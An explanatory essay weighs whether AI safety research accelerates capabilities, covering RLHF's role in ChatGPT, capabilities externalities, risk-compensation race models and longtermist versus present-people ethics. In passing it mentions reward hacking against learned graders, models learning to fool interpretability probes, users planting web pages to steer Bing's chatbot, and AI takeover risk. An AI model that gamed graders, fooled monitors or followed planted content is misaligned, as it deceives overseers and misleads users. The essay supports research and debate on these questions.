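# Does AI safety research also advance AI capabilities, and how much should the far future count?

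## What are the two disputes, and how are they connected?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour that nobody intended. Safety researchers mostly work on the same kinds of model that others are trying to make more powerful, often in the same companies. They disagree about two things. The first is whether safety research also makes AI more capable or brings powerful AI sooner, and whether that is bad. The second is whether people should set priorities in AI by what happens to generations who may not be born for thousands of years. The disputes are connected because, if safety research does speed up AI, people have to decide how much faster progress is worth accepting for a given gain in safety, and the answer depends partly on whose lives they count.

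### Safety, capabilities and results that are both

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as getting a model to write a working program where it used to write a broken one. An example of safety research is finding out how strangers can talk a customer-service chatbot into revealing home addresses, and then training it to refuse.

Researchers use *general capabilities* to mean what a model can do across many ordinary tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. They exclude the endless unusual tasks that a mathematician could define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives current examples, including writing code, creating photorealistic images and answering expert-level questions in mathematics and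 science, but notes that leading systems still fail at some simpler tasks.

The two kinds of research are hard to separate. If a user asks a model to summarise a lease in plain English, in under 200 words, without the landlord's name, a model that follows all of these instructions is easier to direct than one that ignores half of them. That makes it both safer and a better product. The same is true of much of *alignment*, the part of safety research that tries to get a system to do what its developers or users intend. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. The programmer intends the program to win, so a program that wins more often is both better aligned with that intention and more capable.

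Experiments also show the overlap. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the method named in the title (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Their small models got worse on a wide range of tests, but the two larger ones got better at language tasks without worked examples, and models already trained on code got better at programming.

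Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. In their illustration, model B improves on model A only in its safety score, while model C improves in both its safety score and its general capabilities. B and C could look equally good on the safety score alone, but C is harder to judge because a more capable model may avoid more mistakes and may also do more damage. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, gives the example of a language model whose better reasoning helps it avoid harmful answers but might also make it better at deceiving people.

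*Acceleration* is a wider term that means making more powerful AI arrive sooner, by any route. A safety technique can do that without itself making any model smarter, for instance if safer products sell better and the revenue pays for larger models.

### Where the idea of differential progress comes from

A common response to these mixed results is to ask for *differential progress*, an improvement in safety larger than ordinary AI development would have brought. The idea comes from "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002).

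Bostrom doubted that bans on dangerous technologies would work. If a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably build it, and with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many powers can attack with it. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when responsible countries do it.

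In the same passage, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, among the technologies most worth promoting, so he was not arguing for slower AI. He thought superintelligence could help with the other risks and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

The idea changed when researchers applied it to machine learning. A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weaponised virus, but safety and capability are properties of the same model. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who cite Bostrom's paper for the word "differentially", therefore ask researchers to measure both how far a method improves a safety score and how far it moves ordinary measures of capability. They mostly leave out Bostrom's advice to slow the dangerous technology, since they expect other researchers to keep advancing capabilities.

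*Safetywashing* (2024) gives a similar definition: technical improvements that help a system's safety properties more than its other attributes. The title means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. This is harder to do with ordinary computers, because people can more easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one.

### Is the side effect a cost?

Hendrycks and Mazeika are close to the view that capabilities externalities are a serious drawback of safety research. They advise safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities because plenty of other people already do, but they don't call capabilities bad in themselves.

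Others think the effect is too small to matter. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one argument is that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their contribution to progress should be small.

Some people welcome the side effect because it gets safety methods into use. Developers want to release the most capable model they can, so they may skip a method that carries an *alignment tax*, a loss of performance, money or time from making a model safer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, describes a method with a negative tax. The researchers rewarded a model for each sound step in a mathematical solution instead of only for the final answer. They considered this the safer way to train, and hoped other developers would adopt it because it also performed better. They did not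 know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

It is hard to say how common each view is among safety researchers. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, another LessWrong post, reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. They generally disagreed with the statement that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not go ahead, and they had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work. This is weaker support for the welcoming view than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, "some probability" can be tiny, so even someone very worried about side effects could disagree with the statement.

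### Whose future?

Some of the terms used in the dispute about the far future also come from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An *existential risk* ranks highest on both measures. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover. Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk*, reworded the definition to include "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development, which makes it clearer that the idea depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having.

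*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Strong longtermism* goes further and holds that the most important feature of our best options today is their effect on the long-run future. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often taken to be those who already exist. These views disagree most sharply about extinction. A longtermist would usually say that the greatest loss is all the people who might have lived afterwards, while someone with a person-affecting view sees the loss in what happens to the people who die.

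The case for letting the far future dominate rests on the vast number of people who could live in it. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should therefore put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

Others hold that AI safety is justified even without counting the far future, and Bostrom's 2003 paper offers support for their argument. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion or so people then alive, a disaster he placed on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cared only about people already alive, and did not expect their lives to be greatly extended, would therefore treat extinction risk as very important but not overriding.

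Critics think the focus itself is mistaken. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom defined existential risk too narrowly, and so put catastrophes that cause mass suffering without ending humanity in a lesser category.

### One project and one month

A research project could both slightly lower the chance that powerful AI causes human extinction and make that AI arrive a month sooner. A month would be a lot for one project. In the discussion of the RLHF post, one participant guessed that powerful AI would have come only one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

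If the AI turns out well, arriving a month earlier brings its benefits sooner. The harm comes from lost preparation time, because other safety researchers, governments and other institutions all have a month less to work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that institutions' responses may not speed up along with the technology. The lost month can therefore restore some of the risk that the project removed.

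Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, and the project by itself lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The lost month adds back an amount that depends on how fast everyone else's work was reducing the risk. If the risk was falling by 0.25 points a year, the month adds back about 0.02 points, and the project still makes the world safer. If it was falling by 1.7 points a year, the month adds back about 0.14 points, and the project slightly increases the risk overall.

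For someone who counts all future generations equally, a net rise in existential risk of 0.04 of a percentage point far outweighs a head start of one month. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. At that rate, a rise of 0.04 of a point is as bad as a delay of 400,000 years.

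Someone who counts only people alive now also has to weigh the deaths that happen before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 5.1 million a month. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Then a person who dies just before the AI arrives loses the same 1,400 years as a person the AI kills. If the chance that things go well is about 90%, getting superintelligence a month sooner saves about 4.6 million people in expectation. Raising the risk to eight billion people by 0.04 percentage points adds 3.2 million expected deaths. By this count, the project looks worth doing even though it makes extinction more likely.

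The table shows that case between two others. In every row, arriving sooner saves about 4.6 million people now alive, if Bostrom's assumption about medicine holds.

| Risk that the lost month adds (points) | Net change in extinction risk (points) | Expected deaths from extinction, people alive now | Verdict if future generations count | Verdict if only people alive now count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
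| 0.02 | falls by 0.08 | 6.4 million fewer | go ahead | go ahead |
| 0.14 | rises by 0.04 | 3.2 million more | stop | go ahead |
| 0.20 | rises by 0.10 | 8 million more | stop | stop |

With these numbers, the choice of whom to count changes the verdict only if the project raises the risk on balance, and by less than about 0.06 of a point. Outside that range, any disagreement about the verdict comes from the size of the two effects. Even inside it, the verdict depends heavily on what advanced AI would do for medicine. If it did little about ageing, getting it a month sooner would save few lives, and both verdicts in the middle row would be "stop".

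Adding up the lives of present and future people gives nearly all the weight to future people, because they are so numerous. Someone who gives the living a separate and stronger claim could take either side, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that mixed ethical views might or might not share the utilitarian's conclusion.

Bostrom's own papers now include figures both for counting future generations and for counting only people alive today. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this very uncharacteristic of a writer whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom did not present the paper as his whole view. He explained in a note to the forum version that he had planned to analyse the timing in terms of existential risk too, but left that out to keep the text from growing even longer.

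## By what routes can safety research speed up AI or its deployment?

The example at the end of the last section assumed that a safety project could bring powerful AI forward by a month. This could happen in five main ways. Companies may use a safety technique to train stronger models. Reliable and honest models are easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger ones. Researchers who work out what happens inside a model may find better designs. Concern about safety may bring talented people and money to AI companies. Finally, safety work may make a system look safe enough for a developer to release when it would otherwise have held it back.

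### Reusing safety techniques to train stronger models

Process supervision is the step-by-step method that OpenAI's researchers described as having a negative alignment tax. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, GPT-4 generated many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model graded them. The researchers trained one grader by process supervision, using about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps. They trained another by outcome supervision, which checks only final answers, so it learned to accept solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

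Each grader then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The process-supervised grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised grader. The two graders were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a more controlled comparison between smaller models.

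*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among the ways to get more out of an existing model, and puts its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%. In the experiment behind that figure, however, the grader only chose among solutions that GPT-4 could already write. The researchers deliberately did not train GPT-4 on the grades, so their result doesn't show that the method produces a stronger model. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar performance on grade-school mathematics.

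The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process supervision while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model trained against a learned grader also tends to find ways of scoring well without reasoning well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, an early version, with fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. Outcome supervision, which OpenAI's researchers had considered less safe, therefore produced a strong reasoning model. Other developers still use process supervision, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes its use in reasoning systems as increasing.

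AI-generated feedback is a clearer case of reuse. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against written principles, doing some of the work of human raters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek adopted this approach for questions whose answers no program could check, using V3's own votes as the feedback. The company reported much better results in subjective evaluations. It also hoped such feedback would help models improve themselves, which is a capabilities goal.

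However, subjective evaluations can reward pleasant answers as well as clever ones. The feedback also probably did little for DeepSeek's later progress in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company built R1 on V3's base model, which was not trained on this feedback, and reused V3's training examples for non-reasoning tasks.

We can't tell from reuse alone how much sooner anything arrived. If DeepSeek would have come up with its own form of AI feedback three months later, Anthropic's publication saved it three months on one part of one model.

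### Reliable models are easier to sell

Suppose an insurer uses a model to write 1,000 letters a day, and 20 of them contain an invented policy clause. If the staff can't tell which 20, they have to check all 1,000. Safety researchers then train the model to flag letters in which it has low confidence, and it flags 50, including nearly all the bad ones. This training adds no insurance knowledge, but it removes most of the checking, which gives the insurer a reason to buy the model.

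Unreliable systems and confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products, so almost any real improvement in honesty or robustness makes AI more valuable and usually helps sales. For this reason, some researchers reject the idea that such work has no side effects.

Hendrycks accepts that safety is commercially valuable and could therefore hasten powerful AI, but he thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also separates three things that people conflate as truthfulness. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, and he counts it as a capability. He counts the other two as safety goals: calibration, which means being confident to the right degree, and honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents. The insurer's model became better calibrated without becoming more accurate, so it would pass his test even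 though it sold better.

One of his critics agrees that the overall effect is small. The critic roughly estimates that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The commercial mechanism is plausible, but its size is a guess because neither estimate rests on data about sales or investment.

### Understanding a model's internals

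Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. People who expect this work to lead to better models have pointed to a design called H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention, the mechanism by which transformers, the standard language models, compare every word in a text with every other. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. *State space models* instead carry a running summary through the text, which takes less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language.

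To find out why, Fu and colleagues used a test from interpretability research. Olsson and colleagues, who studied the internals of transformers, had argued that most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt comes from finding something that appeared earlier and recalling what followed it. In the test, a model reads a string of letters and must recall the letter that followed a special marker. A small attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models lacked the ability to recall what followed a particular event and to compare items across a text. They designed H3 to do both, and it scored 100%.

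The improvement carried over to ordinary text, as measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. Interpretability had helped to diagnose a weakness in state space models, and fixing it improved them.

But interpretability explains only part of H3's success. The researchers also used a second test, of recalling pairs, from a 2016 paper on a different subject. H3's method of comparing items came from *linear attention*, an existing form of attention that needs less compute. H3 beat the transformer only when the researchers put two ordinary attention layers back in, which lowered its perplexity to 19.6. An older state space model with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of H3's advantage came from combining state space models with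 attention.

Hendrycks wrote that he could not name a state-of-the-art model that owed a gain in accuracy to interpretability. H3 isn't a counterexample, because its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and was compared with transformers of similar size, not with the best models of the day. It does show that somebody had followed the route from interpretability to capabilities by the end of 2022.

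A more recent design change is a borderline case. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a learned filter after the attention step. The filter improved performance and removed *attention sinks*, a quirk earlier researchers had described, in which the first few words of a text attract far too much attention. However, the researchers found the best filter by comparing many variants and explained why it worked afterward.

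Designing a model to be understandable from the start usually makes it perform worse. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, separated a model's internal workings to make them easier to follow. The strictest separation raised the model's prediction error by 8%, and the version they recommend raised it by 2.5%. Their model had only 29 million parameters, but the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also finds that models built to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

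Using interpretability during training looks like a more promising way to improve models. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes predicting what a model would learn from each piece of data, and then intervening so that it learns something else. *Features as Rewards* (2026) tests a related method on hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. When the model has made something up, it can retract or correct the statement, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores the repair. That score becomes the reward in further training. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but in that test the model also produced 32 candidates and kept the best, so training accounts for only part of the reduction.

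If this works on leading models, it will also help sales, because false statements put customers off. But two Goodfire researchers acknowledge that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't go into frontier models yet, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with them. One worry is that a model trained against a probe will learn to fool it.

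### Talent, money and prestige

Safety concerns can also help AI companies that never use a particular safety technique. A gifted engineer who would not join an ordinary software company may join one that promises to handle a dangerous technology responsibly, and the same promise may attract investors. Warnings that AI could be powerful enough to threaten humanity also publicize its potential power.

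The evidence consists of individual cases, which people interpret differently. One is ChatGPT, which drew on the work of an OpenAI alignment team. Critics say it made Google compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI. Others reply that the excitement came largely from OpenAI releasing the product free to everyone. They say Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before and kept it for research, although it expected demonstrations to help it raise money. If they are right, a company can do the safety research without the publicity, and people who worry about acceleration should object to the publicity.

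Some people who cared about safety helped train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 showed how much a company could gain by spending far more on larger models, and this may have sped up the field more than any safety technique did. But these people were trying to advance capabilities, so the case is evidence about what safety-minded people do once they work at AI companies, and only weak evidence about the side effects of safety research.

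Talented employees can also push a company to be more careful about safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that valuable employees can bargain for the precautions they think best by threatening to quit. A safety-minded engineer may therefore both strengthen a company and restrain it. Which effect is larger depends on the person and the company, and nobody has a good way to weigh one against the other. Hendrycks also warns against taking the publicity argument too far. Any discussion of extreme risk might attract investment, so a rule against discussion that could do so would stop people from warning about the danger at all.

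### Safety work that makes riskier releases acceptable

Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe equals a system's capability multiplied by a hazard rate, and that a developer will release any system with a risk of up to 5%. At a hazard rate of 0.05 percentage points per unit of capability, it can release a system with a capability of 100. If safety researchers then halve the hazard rate, that system's risk falls to 2.5%, but the developer can instead release a more useful system, with a capability of 200, at the same 5% risk as before.

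This result assumes that the developer has a limit, can build the more capable system and judges the risk correctly. The table shows what happens when each assumption is changed separately.

| What decides the release | Capability before | Capability after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% limit, with stronger systems available | 100 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| A 5% limit, but nobody can build beyond 120 | 100 | 120 | 5% | 3% |
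| Competition: the developer releases its best system, whatever the risk | 200 | 200 | 10% | 5% |
| A 5% limit, but the hazard rate has really fallen by only a quarter | 100 | 200 | 5% | 7.5% |
| A 5% limit, with a single system of capability 160 to release or hold back | none released | 160 | 0% | 4% |

In this example, the research has its full benefit when developers are careless. They would have released their most powerful system anyway, so a lower hazard rate makes that release less dangerous. The worst results come from a developer that is cautious but mistaken, or one whose limit is higher than the rest of society would accept. In the last row, safety research leads to the release of a system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, and that system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe.

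Real companies may not operate under a fixed risk limit. Redwood's post estimates that AI companies will impose perhaps a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. A government that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than debate the exact limit. According to the post, if a company claimed to meet a legal limit, an unreliable risk assessment would be a greater concern than too high a limit. The table's fourth row is therefore more worrying than its first.

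Several formal models replace the fixed limit with a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies cut precautions to improve their chances of winning, which encourages their rivals to do the same. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

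Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of how a safety breakthrough affects such a race. Each company trades off safety against performance, and the breakthrough lets it have more of either. Companies may use some of the gain to improve performance, much as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit of seatbelts, but when AI companies compete, it can cancel the whole safety benefit of a breakthrough.

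As in the table, companies already pushing performance as far as they practically can keep the safety gain, because they cannot trade it for more performance. If companies hold back somewhat, small safety advances may not reduce risk at all until a large one arrives. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

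Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives figures for a similar race, in which three companies compete to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes these two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as forecasts.

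If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But more productive safety research leaves less danger for a further month of delay to remove, so the companies gain less by waiting. They raise the share for capabilities research to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this risk compensation cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain in the model, though the exact figures depend heavily on the assumed starting point.

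### Do cautious companies fall behind?

According to an argument made on an effective altruism forum, more safety research leaves a more reckless company in the lead when there is no regulation, because companies can ignore the research. Cautious companies adopt the new tests and safeguards and slow down, so reckless ones get ahead. More capable companies then attract more investment and can use their own models to build the next ones, which widens the lead.

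The author thinks the argument's weakest premise is perhaps that higher safety standards slow a company down. This is plausible for long tests, retraining after a failed test and refusing profitable contracts, but wrong for methods that also improve the product, since even a reckless company would want those. So the argument applies only to precautions that slow a company down, which excludes much of the research described above.

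A small lead may also fail to grow. Redwood's post notes that advances spread between companies through products, new hires and conversations, and the forum author admits that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. In Gan's model, when one company holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize for winning is. In the main scenario, a company that holds back a lot gets its rivals to slow part of the way.

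Another assumption of the forum argument is that companies are cautious or reckless by nature. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that people also responded to their opponent's last move. A cautious company that loses ground may therefore become less cautious. That would keep the race closer than the forum argument predicts, but make both companies less safe. A simplified game is only weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but the result counts against assuming that attitudes stay fixed.

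The forum author wants governments to enforce safety standards on every company. In Gan's model, such standards reduce the risk, but less than a limit on speed would. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies would put everything else into capabilities research. A common limit on capabilities research, set to serve the companies' joint interests, would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance to 6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore expects it could reduce the risk without slowing the race.

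## Did human-feedback training, developed partly for safety, speed up AI?

Critics who say that safety research has already sped up AI often point to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, a method that some of its developers had worked on as a first step towards alignment. One of them, Paul Christiano, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two estimated how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT.

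### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but not the habit of answering questions. If a user types "How do I reset my password?", the model may continue with more questions, because help pages often list questions together.

Developers usually start to correct this with *imitation learning*, also called supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

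P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The language model then writes many new answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally lower the score if the language model moves too far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. This method lets developers train the language model on far more answers than anyone could read. But the model learns to produce what people rate highly, and people sometimes rate wrong answers highly because they look right.

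### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on human judgements, which are expensive to collect. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback from a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing.

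Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published the results that year. You On AI Field Guide's *Paul Christiano* describes one experiment in which a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to write a formula for. The figure learned from a person who compared short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. It got human feedback on less than 1% of its attempts to move.

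Christiano was more interested in tasks that people can't easily judge, such as checking a very long program. He hoped to handle these with methods like *debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Such methods also depend on costly human judgements, so he wanted to get the simple version working first.

Applying the method to language models took longer. A prototype in 2017, using an older type of model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. It completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, though Christiano had aimed for the first half of 2018. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of applying it, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed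 instructions better. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a web app at the end of November 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), it had 100 million users in January by some estimates, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

### Was it RLHF or the chat window?

Habryka credited RLHF with most of this success because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than imitation learning could. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

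Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on good example conversations. The underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, but few people had noticed because OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. ChatGPT let anyone talk to a model in a browser for free. Another participant mentioned CharacterAI, whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to get their personalities mainly from prompts and from training on role-play dialogue. But CharacterAI may also have used RLHF on the underlying models, so this example only weakly supports Christiano's claim.

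Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a more direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and released 003 days before ChatGPT. Christiano saw side-by-side comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. Another participant in the discussion found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better on its first day, and doubted that a convenient interface could explain the difference.

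Comparing 002 with 003 shows only what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, because both models learned from human feedback. OpenAI had trained 002 on answers from its models that human reviewers had rated highly. It may also have trained 003 on newer data or improved it in other ways. If so, RLHF accounts for only part of an already modest difference, which supports Christiano's argument. ChatGPT's better memory in long conversations may likewise have come from being able to read more text at once rather than from RLHF.

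However, average quality on ordinary tasks may be the wrong thing to compare. A bank considering a chatbot cares more about whether it will insult a customer than whether its typical answer is 5% better. One participant guessed that RLHF makes models only slightly better at giving good answers but does more to help them avoid bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers.

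Habryka thought he had found evidence of this in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, that soon became notorious for its hostile replies. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a chatbot was commercially viable, and he predicted that Microsoft would need it to fix Sydney.

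This argument starts from a guess about how Microsoft trained the model. Even if the guess is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It searched the web, and some users planted pages to steer its answers. It also often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, whose developers had not used RLHF either. That suggests Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he doubted it and offered to bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without RLHF.

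If Gwern was right, Sydney also shows that a large company was willing to release a chatbot without RLHF. Anthropic reportedly kept a similar assistant for research, and no boom followed. These cases fit Christiano's view that the release itself caused most of the excitement. Habryka's argument is stronger for what came next, because a company that keeps apologising for its chatbot will find it harder to turn the excitement into lasting sales.

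### How soon would others have used RLHF?

If another company would have developed RLHF a few months later, the OpenAI team sped things up by at most those few months. Christiano thought somebody would certainly have developed it. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Patel, in *John Schulman*, also credits Schulman with leading its creation. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano expected Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work.

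Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said that RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would persuade him more. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, he knew of no other capabilities lab that had set up an RLHF team between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

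*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as products of RLHF. All three companies had direct links to the original work. DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving had since moved there from OpenAI. The companies' use of RLHF therefore doesn't show how soon an unconnected company would have thought of it.

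Another participant argued that Christiano's work either did nothing for safety, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or made him responsible for the acceleration, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different way. Even if companies would eventually have adopted RLHF, having it a year early could give safety researchers a year's head start on studying its failures. If others wouldn't have developed it, he would still have to weigh the acceleration against the benefits, which might be larger.

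He conceded that the early start had been worth less than he hoped. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and waited for others to develop RLHF.

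### How much money and time was ChatGPT worth?

Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He said that other things had also influenced investment, such as GPT-3, Google's choices and the surprising success of transformers. If each were credited with an effect this large, he argued, the total would be many times the variation in investment that needed explaining.

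Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He supposed that the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it had to account for 8–20% of that amount, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

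Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to agree. He also found a mistake in his own objection. Separate events' contributions to *variance*, the square of the typical variation, have to add up to 100%, but their effects in dollars do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT was therefore compatible with effects from everything else on his list.

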